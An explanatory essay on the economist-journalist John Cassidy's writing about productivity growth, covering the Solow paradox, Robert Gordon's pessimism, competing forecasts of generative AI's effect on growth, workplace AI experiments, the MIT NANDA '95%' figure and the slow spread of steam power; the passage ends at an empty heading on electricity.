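# John Cassidy on AI and productivity growth

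## Productivity growth and Cassidy's writing on the internet, 2000 to 2016

John Cassidy is a British-American journalist who has been on the staff of The New Yorker since 1995 and writes its economics column, The Financial Page. His books include *Dot.con* (2002), about the internet stock bubble, and *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), a history that runs from the Industrial Revolution to AI. He has returned repeatedly to the puzzle that computers and the internet changed how almost everyone works, yet for long stretches official figures showed little growth in output per hour of work. He wrote about the internet's part in this puzzle in 2000, 2013 and 2016. In August 2025 he raised the same puzzle about generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code or images.

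### Two measures of productivity

Labor productivity, the standard official measure, is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labor or capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the two with three imaginary companies that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labor productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so Alice and Bob use the same total resources to dig the same trench, and their TFP is equal. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but they dig a mile and a half a day. His TFP is higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules or trains better, though it is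 hard to say exactly why.

The two measures fit together in a formula, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook derives from a model by the economist Robert Solow:

growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share of income × growth in workers' skills and experience)

If capital earns a third of all income and capital per hour grows by 3% a year, capital adds one percentage point to labor productivity growth. If better skills add another 0.2 points and TFP grows by 0.8%, labor productivity grows by 2%. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions they can measure from labor productivity growth. The result includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology.

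GDP growth roughly equals growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour, or labor productivity. If hours grow by 0.5% a year and labor productivity by 1.5%, the economy grows by about 2%. With baby boomers retiring and women's participation in the workforce no longer rising, the United States has come to depend more on productivity for its growth. The usual productivity figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2023. They leave out general government, whose output statisticians estimate mainly from what it pays its staff, a method that builds in little or no productivity growth. Since 1947, labor productivity in the nonfarm business sector has risen by about 2.1% a year.

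Productivity growth matters to the public because a company that gets more out of each hour of work can afford to pay higher wages. Cassidy wrote in 2016 that pay and productivity had until recently tended to move one for one. Both rose quickly from 1945 to 1973, and both slowed sharply from 1973 to 1995. After that, wages fell behind productivity. Some economists attribute the gap to the rising cost of benefits such as health insurance, and others to a larger share for profits. Cassidy argued that healthy productivity growth is still necessary for rising living standards, even if it no longer guarantees them.

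### The Solow paradox and the late-1990s boom

In 1987 Solow wrote in the Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had bought huge amounts of computing power, yet output per worker had stagnated for more than a decade. This became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox. In *The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History*, Cassidy (2025) lists three explanations economists gave. Some blamed managers for using the new machines badly. Others thought computers mattered less than older inventions such as the steam engine and electricity. A third group blamed errors in the data and argued that the paradox disappeared when these were corrected.

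These explanations lead to different expectations. If managers are at fault, the gains should arrive once companies learn. If computers are a lesser invention, big gains may never come. If the data are wrong, the gains have already happened.

A Brookings (1998) paper on the paradox points out that when statisticians adjust for quality, they count a better computer as more capital. The company that buys it should then show higher labor productivity, but the computer will not by itself raise TFP. A rise in TFP across the industries that use computers would therefore mean that companies had also found better ways to work.

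By the end of the 1990s the paradox seemed to be over. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*, the annual rate rises from 1.1% in 1995 to 3.8% in 1999. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a deep-seated shift in the economy that was still developing. People spoke of a "New Economy" and of a third industrial revolution, driven by the internet as earlier ones had been by steam and electricity.

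Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known doubter. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he removed the part of the revival that he attributed to the business cycle and found that the rest had occurred in durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers. He found no revival of the trend in the other 88% of the private economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Information Technology and Productivity* (2000) gives a breakdown. Outside durable manufacturing, companies had invested heavily and capital per worker had risen, but falling TFP had cancelled nearly all of the benefit, leaving trend labor productivity growth less than a tenth of a percentage point higher. This was a problem for the New Economy story, in which the companies buying computers were supposed to be the ones becoming more productive.

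Gordon also had reasons to expect little from the internet. He argued that much of its use moved existing activities from one medium to another. Much of the investment was defensive. A bookseller such as Borders had to spend money online because Amazon had arrived, and this protected its market share but added little for society. Online shops duplicated mail-order catalogs, which continued to be sent out. Some of what people did online at work, such as trading stocks, was consumption on company time.

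Cassidy published his first long article on the subject in The New Yorker in November 2000, in the middle of this argument. Dollars & Sense's *Is the "New Economy" More Productive?* gives its title as "The Productivity Miracle" and lists it, next to Gordon's paper, among the resources for a skeptical account of the boom. Cassidy knew the skeptic's case by about then, since he recalled in 2016 that Gordon had explained parts of it to him over lunch in Chicago some fifteen years earlier.

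The argument was hard to settle partly because the productivity estimates kept being revised. Early estimates put productivity growth in 1999 and 2000 at 3.4%. Fuller data cut that to 2.6%, which Dollars & Sense took as proof that the New Economy had been oversold. Later revisions raised the figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics series that runs to 2018 shows 3.8% for 1999 and 3.3% for 2000. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions, optimistic or pessimistic, from a year or two of new productivity data.

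Productivity growth after the stock bubble burst in 2000 also counted against Gordon's view at first. It rose to 4.3% in 2002 and was still 2.9% in 2004, long after a passing effect of the boom should have worn off, but then it slowed.

### "What Happened to the Internet Productivity Miracle?"

Cassidy reviewed the episode in *What Happened to the Internet Productivity Miracle?*, published in The New Yorker on April 4, 2013. The table compares the growth rates he gave with simple averages of the official annual rates as they stood several years later.

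| Period | Cassidy's figure, 2013 | Average of later official rates | Years to double at Cassidy's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–96 | 1.5% | not in the series | 48 |
| 1996–2000 | 2.75% | 2.8% | 26 |
| 2001–04 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 21 |
| 2005–12 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 48 |

His figures have held up well. The revised rate for 2005–12 is a little higher, but 2009 and 2010 raised the average considerably. Productivity grew by 3.6% and 3.4% in those years as employers cut jobs during and after the recession. Without them, the average is about 1.2%.

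Cassidy used doubling times to show how much a gap of 1.25 percentage points matters. At 2.75% a year, he wrote, living standards double in about twenty-six years, assuming that wages follow productivity. At 1.5% they take forty-eight. These numbers come from the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time in years by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate (72 ÷ 2.75 = 26.2 and 72 ÷ 1.5 = 48). The exact formula, ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate as a decimal), gives 25.6 and 46.6 years. The rule is most accurate near 8% and slightly overstates the time at low rates, but the error doesn't affect Cassidy's point. After twenty-six years, output per hour has doubled at 2.75% growth but risen by less than half at 1.5%.

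Productivity growth was even lower in the two most recent years, at 0.6% and 0.7%. At that rate, productivity would take more than a century to double, though Cassidy called this a worst case and warned against extrapolating from so little data.

Cassidy then went through the optimists' defenses, including the claim that the Great Recession had distorted the figures. In an ordinary slump, companies keep more staff than they need, so output per worker falls and then recovers with demand. Cassidy answered that employers had hoarded little labor this time and had laid off millions. He also pointed out that output per hour was already growing by only 1.4% a year from 2005 to 2007, before the recession really began. This second answer is the stronger one, and later research supports it. Brookings' *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2016) reports similar slowdowns in 28 of 29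 other countries, and they remain in 24 of them when the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 are excluded.

The defense Cassidy took most seriously was that it might be too soon to judge, since steam power had taken decades to reach factories and railways. He quoted Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, who imagined students in 2095 explaining that Gordon had been wrong because he overlooked inventions that were at an early stage but already visible in 2012, including "cheap AI."

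Cassidy concluded that "the burden of proof lies with the optimists." He cited a study by two Chicago Fed economists, who found that productivity growth slowed between the 1990s and the 2000s in all but one of twenty-one advanced countries, the exception being Switzerland. He still expected some recovery as the economy strengthened. His conclusion was a careful judgment about the evidence, because nobody can refute "too soon to judge" at the time, so people who rely on that argument ought to say what would count against them.

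### The column of August 2016

Productivity growth had not recovered by August 2016, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had fallen for a third straight quarter, the longest such run since 1979. Cassidy returned to the subject in a New Yorker column that month, which he began with a parable. In 1890, two friends move furniture with a donkey and cart. They make two deliveries a day at $55 each in today's money, spend $10 on costs such as feeding the donkey, and take home $50 each. Fifteen years later, they buy a truck with a bank loan. It carries heavier loads, so they can charge $110 per delivery, and it is fast enough for four deliveries a day, which brings in $440. After paying $40 for gas and interest, they earn $200 each, four times as much as before.

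If their hours stay the same, their labor productivity has quadrupled, and much of the gain comes from capital, the truck. Cassidy admitted that the story leaves out competition, which would push their prices down. It also depends on their finding enough customers, a condition he mentioned only in passing.

Cassidy then considered three explanations for the productivity slowdown: that it was only a measurement error, that weak demand had caused it, and that Gordon was right.

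Martin Feldstein of Harvard had argued that official statistics understate the growth of output and incomes because they miss much of the value of new products. Such errors could explain the slowdown only if they had grown much larger after 2004. Cassidy cited a study by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, who found that errors in the technology sector had been just as large during the boom. They also found that the slowdown extended well beyond the industries whose output is hard to measure, and that many benefits of smartphones and search engines fall outside market activity altogether.

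Other estimates of the measurement error reached similar conclusions. Productivity growth that is 1.5 points lower for eleven years leaves output about 15% below where it would have been. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) notes that digital technology industries made up only about 7.7% of GDP in 2004, which is too small a share to account for a gap of that size. Syverson (2016) found that the size of the slowdown in different countries was unrelated to how heavily they produced or consumed information technology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncounted technology is the cause. Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Which Productivity Puzzle?* cites an estimate by Philippe Aghion and colleagues of the growth that statisticians miss when new products replace old ones. This missed growth accounts for 0.28 points of a 1.75-point decline,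 or about a sixth. Mismeasurement therefore explains a modest part of the slowdown. Cassidy still had some doubts because economies are shifting toward services such as health care, where output is hard to measure.

Cassidy thought the explanation that might survive further scrutiny was weak demand. Since the recession, many companies had seen too few customers to justify new equipment. They held cash or bought back their own shares, and when orders picked up, they hired people to work with their existing machines. Employment looked healthy while output per hour stalled. On this view, nothing was wrong with the technology, and sustained stimulus could restart investment. He recommended the work of Nicholas Kaldor and P. J. Verdoorn, who had studied the link between rising demand and rising productivity decades earlier.

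The economist Matias Vernengo thought Cassidy was right on this point. In Naked Keynesianism's *Cassidy on the productivity puzzle* (2016), he focused on the condition about finding enough customers, because nobody buys a truck to make deliveries that no one has ordered. He also identified the central dispute, which is whether productivity growth drives GDP growth or the reverse. The two rise and fall together, but that correlation cannot show which is the cause. Slower investment does seem to have contributed to the American slowdown. *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021), published by Conversable Economist, attributes about a third of it to slower growth in capital per hour. The other two-thirds has other causes, and weak demand after 2008 cannot explain a slowdown that started around 2005.

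### Gordon's thesis and the replies to it

Gordon had by then expanded his explanation, which Cassidy called the darkest, into a long book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He divides modern history into three industrial revolutions and considers the second, which brought electricity, the internal-combustion engine and indoor plumbing, the most important. According to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*, these inventions were largely responsible for about eighty years of relatively rapid growth from 1890 to 1972, because their offshoots (air travel, home appliances, interstate highways) took so long to run their course. The third, the computer revolution, began around 1960 and had a much shorter effect. Computers replaced much clerical drudgery in the 1970s and 1980s, and the web brought one more burst of growth. After 2000, in Gordon's account, inventors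 turned to smaller and smarter devices for entertainment and communication. In talks he showed pictures of a flushing toilet and an iPhone and asked audiences which they would rather give up.

Gordon can draw some support from work on research itself. Conversable Economist reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a 23-fold increase in the number of American researchers since 1930 and concluded that innovations have become substantially more costly to produce.

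Cochrane (2016) disputes the thesis in *Gordon on Growth*. He suspects that government has made the economy sclerotic while the supply of good ideas remains healthy, and he hopes, without much argument, that information and biology will yet do what electricity and fossil fuels did. Daron Acemoglu's criticism is stronger. In MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), he objects that Gordon treats innovation like "manna from heaven" and never explains where it comes from. Without that explanation, Gordon can show convincingly that past inventions differed in their effects, but he has little basis for predicting what the next ones will do. Productivity growth had been poor for more than twenty years before 1996, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the boom that followed. Gordon's best answer is that the boom lasted only about nine years.

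Cassidy concluded that all three explanations had some merit. He gave Gordon's considerable weight because the slowdown had begun more than forty years earlier and had let up for only one decade. He asked how long something has to last before people stop calling it temporary. He allowed that artificial intelligence, robotics and "Big Data" might eventually lift productivity onto a much higher path and prove the pessimists wrong, but for the time being, he wrote, "we appear to be living in Gordon's fallen world." He had little reason to change his mind during the rest of the decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019* puts average growth from 2007 to 2019 at 1.4% a year.

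## Forecasts of AI's effect on growth, from 2023 onward

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists began estimating how much generative AI would add to productivity growth, which had averaged 1.4% a year from 2007 to 2019. In March 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated the boost at just under 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to double that rate. A year later Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize that fall, estimated it at little more than a tenth of a point. Both began by counting the tasks in each occupation that AI could perform. They disagreed about how soon companies would hand those tasks to AI and how much the companies would gain from doing so.

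### The workplace experiments

Counting the tasks AI might help with doesn't show how much it would help, so researchers gave AI tools to some workers and compared them with workers who didn't have the tools. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts the speedups in controlled experiments at between 14% and 56%. In his August 2025 column, Cassidy cited three studies from 2023 whose results span that range.

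Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to write short documents such as press releases and reports. Everyone did the first task unaided, and a random half got access to ChatGPT before the second. On the second task, those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time than the others, and graders from the same occupations rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained the most.

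In the programming trial, Sida Peng and colleagues at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. With so few participants, the true time saving could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 89%. Microsoft and GitHub also had a commercial interest in the result because they sell Copilot.

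Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Issues resolved per hour rose by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, but hardly at all for the most experienced agents. The study was not a randomized trial, but it followed people doing their normal jobs for months, which makes it a better guide than the other two studies to what an employer would see.

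Later trials had more varied results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked 25% faster and did better work. On a task chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks.

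METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. The 16 experienced developers in its study worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They believed AI had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included zero. METR suspected the true gain was larger, because many developers refused to submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

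These experiments measure time on particular tasks. A marketer who finishes a press release 40% sooner raises the company's output per hour only by doing something useful with the time saved, and press releases may be a small part of the job. Forecasters therefore need further assumptions to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effect on individual tasks.

### Acemoglu's calculation

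Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, made those assumptions explicit. He used a version of Hulten's theorem. It holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If costs fall by 10% in activities that make up 5% of GDP, TFP rises by 0.5%. His forecast for ten years has three inputs:

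gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of these that are profitable to automate within ten years × average cost saving

19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The estimate that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI builds on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains, their method counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes while preserving quality. Companies would automate 23% of the exposed tasks within the decade, or only 4.6% of all tasks.

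To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the 40% from the writing experiment and the 14% from customer support, which gives 27% of labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the saving is 14.4% of total cost. He left out the Copilot trial, but including it would make little difference, raising the average labor saving to about 37% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

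Acemoglu regarded even 0.66% as an upper limit, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear instructions and an obvious measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context, such as diagnosing a patient with an unusual cough. He lowered his estimate to 0.53% over ten years to allow for smaller savings on hard tasks.

GDP should rise by more than total factor productivity (TFP), because higher productivity also makes new investment worthwhile. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. In standard growth models, the eventual effect on GDP is the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. With a labor share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by 1.1%, the bottom of his range, while the top requires a larger investment boom.

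The 23% is the weakest of the three inputs. It comes from an MIT study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building systems that inspect or recognize things with the wages of the people who do that work now. A company may have to pay for a custom system to check its bread for defects, but it can buy a subscription to a generative AI tool that helps with emails. Generative AI could therefore be profitable for a much larger share of tasks, and the forecast rises in proportion to that share.

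### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

In Goldman's March 2023 report, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues judged 13 of 39 types of work activity to be exposed to AI. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and excluded jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labor. They estimated that about two-thirds of American occupations were exposed to some degree, and that AI could do about a quarter of all current work.

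Hatzius and colleagues then counted gains from two groups. Most workers would keep their jobs and use some of the time saved to produce more. Others, about 7% of employees in an illustrative calculation, would lose their jobs to AI and eventually find new ones. To estimate the gains for the first group, the economists cited studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where labor productivity growth rose by two to three percentage points a year. They acknowledged these results were hard to extrapolate. Early adopters are also likely to be the companies with the most to gain.

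The estimated boost to American labor productivity growth was just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or about 15% in total. The estimate for the world was an eventual 7% increase in annual GDP. This is a one-time rise in the level of output, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year if it takes a decade.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, also from 2023, is best known for valuing 63 business uses of the technology at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It estimates that generative AI will add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth through 2040, or 0.5 to 3.4 points when combined with all other automation, including robots. McKinsey modeled adoption separately from technical capability and expected half of today's work activities to be automated sometime between 2030 and 2060. This thirty-year window accounts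 for much of the spread in its estimates.

### Where the gap comes from

| Forecast | What it covers | Addition to annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US GDP, ten years from 2024 | 0.11–0.16 |
| McKinsey, generative AI | Labor productivity, through 2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
| McKinsey, all automation | Labor productivity, through 2040 | 0.5–3.4 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | US labor productivity, ten years after widespread adoption | Just under 1.5 |

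Goldman's 1.5 points is a gain in labor productivity, which also benefits from new investment, so comparing it with Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.066 points a year overstates the gap. If hours worked don't change, Acemoglu's GDP gain of at least 1.1% is also a gain in labor productivity, and Goldman's 15% is about fourteen times as large.

Goldman counts 25% of work as exposed to AI and Acemoglu counts 20%, which explains a factor of only about 1.25 in the difference between their forecasts. Adoption explains a factor of more than four, because Goldman's ten years begin once AI is in wide use, while Acemoglu assumes companies will automate just 23% of the exposed tasks by the end of his decade. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from Goldman's larger estimated gains per task and its assumption that displaced workers move into productive new jobs.

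Goldman also made a forecast with dates, which is much closer to Acemoglu's. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the boost to American growth at 0.4 points by 2034, with the first measurable effects in 2027. So the bank's economists also expected most of the benefit to arrive late. News coverage of the 1.5-point figure often left out that it depended on widespread adoption.

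In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel showed how sensitive Acemoglu's formula is to its inputs. They kept his formula but replaced his numbers with others from the research literature. Their estimates of AI's effect ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68, about half of Goldman's estimate.

### Objections to Acemoglu

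Some critics object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* begins with the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. It could automate more tasks, help workers with the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two, but new tasks and products have been a large part of the gains from earlier technologies. Nobody could have calculated the value of the internet from a list of the tasks office workers performed in 1990.

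*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study in which companies that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products. But the gains were concentrated among larger companies, and some may have come at the expense of competitors, which would add nothing to total growth. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter. In the MIT article, he raises the question of where they will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet." He also argues that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, would raise GDP while making society worse off.

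Another objection is that Acemoglu's forecast leaves out AI's effect on science. If AI speeds up research, new technologies could appear faster, and the gains would continue after every exposed task had been automated. Acemoglu excluded these gains because they may not arrive within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) calls Acemoglu's paper misleading if large benefits come in years ten to fifteen, even if its wording is literally defensible. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the 0.66% figure to judge AI in general, but it does not affect the ten-year forecast.

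Economists also disagree about how much growth would rise if research sped up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Charles Jones on "weak links," the slow steps that hold back a process when everything else speeds up. If clinical trials account for half the time it takes to develop a drug, making every other step instantaneous would only double the pace of development. The paper also cites a model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

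The objection that has gained the most force since 2024 is that AI keeps improving. Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings come from experiments with models now several generations old. Forecasters have underestimated this kind of progress before. In 2017 McKinsey gave 2027 as the earliest year machines might match the median person at understanding language, and by 2023 it thought they already had. If better models doubled both the share of tasks worth automating and the saving on each, Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of about 2.6% over ten years. That would raise GDP growth by roughly 0.4 points a year, as much as Goldman expects by 2034.

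### Acemoglu and Goldman in 2026

As of June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years, with companies profitably automating about 5% of tasks, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. Responding to the point that models are improving, he said that truly large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI," meaning AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work, and he doubted that this was near.

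In an interview with Goldman Sachs the same month, Acemoglu gave a more practical reason for caution. He said most employers lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications built on the models, an AI equivalent of Microsoft Office. He made an exception for software engineering, where the models are already capable and users know how to check the output. That exception weakens his case somewhat, because better applications could spread the same gains to other occupations without anything close to AGI.

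Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the 2023 report, told the same program that his baseline was still a 15% rise in productivity after full adoption. He expected about 9% of American workers to be displaced over ten years and then find other jobs. So far he saw only a narrow drag of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month in fields such as technology, consulting and graphic design. Neil Thompson of MIT, a co-author of the computer vision study, explained why adoption might lag far behind what AI can do. A system that could advise patients, for example, first needs access to their private records, and even then it may cost more than it saves.

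### Forecasts in Cassidy's writing

Cassidy has paid more attention to what happens to workers than to the size of the gain. His essay *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*, published in The New Yorker in April 2025, approached AI through the history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. He returned to this history in EconoFact's *Capitalism Through the Centuries* (2026). Most Luddites were skilled artisans, and the new machines did their work more cheaply and productively. They first petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws protecting their trades, and turned to violence after it ignored them. Cassidy considers their opposition perfectly logical from their point of view. The comparison is especially relevant to Goldman's forecast, which depends on displaced workers finding productive new jobs within a reasonable time.

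Cassidy has been noncommittal about growth forecasts. In his August 2025 column, he relied on the workplace experiments and asked why more companies weren't seeing similar benefits in their profits. He did not mention Acemoglu or any bank's growth forecast. In March 2026, according to MIT's *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), he highlighted an essay by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, but it was about how to build AI that helps workers. A month later he told EconoFact that he expected significant job losses but was skeptical of "massive, massive job displacement." He said he was "sort of agnostic" about whether AI would be the huge shock that people were predicting, since he is not a technologist, and that he was very wary of long-term predictions.

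## Cassidy's August 2025 column and the history of steam and electricity

In his column of August 25, 2025, Cassidy asked why companies were earning so little from generative AI when so many people used it at work. Economists at Stanford, Clemson and the World Bank had found in a survey that June and July that 45.6% of workers used AI tools. Yet a team associated with MIT's Media Lab reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return on generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. Cassidy suggested that this might be a new version of the Solow paradox.

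He considered several explanations. One was poor management, which was familiar from the Solow paradox. The MIT team thought success depended on a company's approach to AI, not on the quality of the model. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, fewer than half of chief executives were confident that their chief information officers were "AI-savvy." Another was that the tools weren't good enough yet. A lawyer in the MIT report liked ChatGPT for first drafts but complained that it forgot what clients preferred and repeated its mistakes. Cassidy also pointed out that about fifty million Americans work in hospitality, retail, construction, real estate and care, where he saw little immediate use for AI. Finally, he argued that even the most transformative technologies take a long time to spread.

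Poor management, weak tools and slow diffusion might only delay the gains. But if AI has few uses in sectors that employ close to a third of American workers, its total effect will be smaller no matter how long companies wait.

Cassidy's question was about profits, whereas the Solow paradox is about output per hour, and the two can diverge. If every law firm learned to draft contracts in half the time, competition might push down fees until clients received all the benefit. The firms' labor productivity would have risen without increasing their profits. A lack of profits is therefore weak evidence that productivity has not improved.

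### The 95% figure

The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote for Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Early coverage in Fortune (2025) gave a larger sample than the report does, with 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed.

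Challapally and colleagues defined success in two ways. In the main text, a specialized AI tool succeeded if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success meant use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and they assessed the financial return six months after the pilot. They gave these shares of organizations reaching each stage:

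| Stage | General chatbots | Specialized tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organization outside the bottom-right cell, even the 40% that never looked into specialized tools. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. The report's own numbers therefore imply that 75% of these pilots failed, so news stories were wrong to say that 95% of AI pilots fail. For general chatbots, four out of five pilots led to full use. Challapally and colleagues excluded chatbots because they thought the tools mainly helped individuals and did little for profits. That may be true, but it doesn't justify their statement that 95% of organizations got "zero return."

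Critics objected to the figure as soon as it spread. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the report never explains how its authors arrived at it. BigDATAwire pointed out that the study counted any pilot without sustained profit gains as a failure, even if it helped in other ways. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute told people not to rely on the study at all. Challapally and colleagues themselves acknowledged that their figures came from interviews rather than company accounts, that the people who agreed to talk may have been unusual, and that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

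They also had a stake in the answer. They concluded that AI tools were failing because the tools couldn't remember or learn, and they named NANDA's own framework as part of the solution. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) found no sign that they had skewed the results but advised readers to consider the source. It also cited two earlier surveys. Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. The rates probably differ so much because the studies defined failure differently.

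Probably few companies had earned measurable profits from specialized AI tools by mid-2025. This supports Cassidy's question, but not the 95% figure he used to introduce it. He called the report more nuanced than the coverage of it and tried without success to reach its authors, but he didn't examine how they had calculated the figure. The report also partly answers his puzzle. Employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, often without the company's knowledge, and any time they saved could easily go unnoticed in the companies' accounts.

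### Steam

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Most of the economy can use them, but their full benefits come only with complementary investment, such as new equipment, skills and ways of working. Cassidy's main example was steam. He wrote that James Watt invented his engine in 1769, but that thirty years later most British cotton factories still ran on water wheels, partly because coal was hard to transport. In his account, this changed only with the steam railways of the early nineteenth century.

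The economic historian Nicholas Crafts has measured how fast steam spread and how much it added to growth. The table uses his figures from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). The shares cover steam, water and wind power in the whole British economy.

| Period | Steam's share of power at the end | Steam's addition to annual labor productivity growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
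| 1760–1800 | 21% | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 46% | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | no figure | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 90% | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 98% (1907) | 0.21 |

Cassidy was right about the delay. In 1800 water still supplied 71% of power, and steam had almost no effect on productivity growth until after 1830. Crafts puts the major effect about eighty years after Watt's engine and, in the published version of the paper (Crafts 2004), the peak effect about a hundred years after it.

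Cassidy's explanation for the delay is weaker. Steam had already caught up with water power by 1830, the year the first major railway opened, between Liverpool and Manchester. Before that, canals had been supplying growing industrial cities. The bigger problem was the engine. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Even in a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal for the same work, but they became economical for textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost had fallen to £8, and by 1910 to £4.

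Railways mattered mostly as a use of steam, accounting for 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points that steam added to annual growth between 1850 and 1870. So the largest gains came from an application that hadn't existed when Watt patented his engine, and from seventy years of improvements to the engine. This makes the comparison with AI somewhat more hopeful than it is in Cassidy's column. If steam was slow to raise growth mainly because early engines were inefficient, a technology that improves faster should raise growth sooner.

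Crafts's figures are less encouraging about the size of the gains. Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than the 0.68 percentage points that information technology added between 1974 and 1990, when Solow could not find the effect of computers in the statistics. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers. Goldman Sachs's estimate for generative AI, just under 1.5 points a year, is about four times steam's peak contribution. Crafts left out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy. He thinks they were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterward.

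### Electricity

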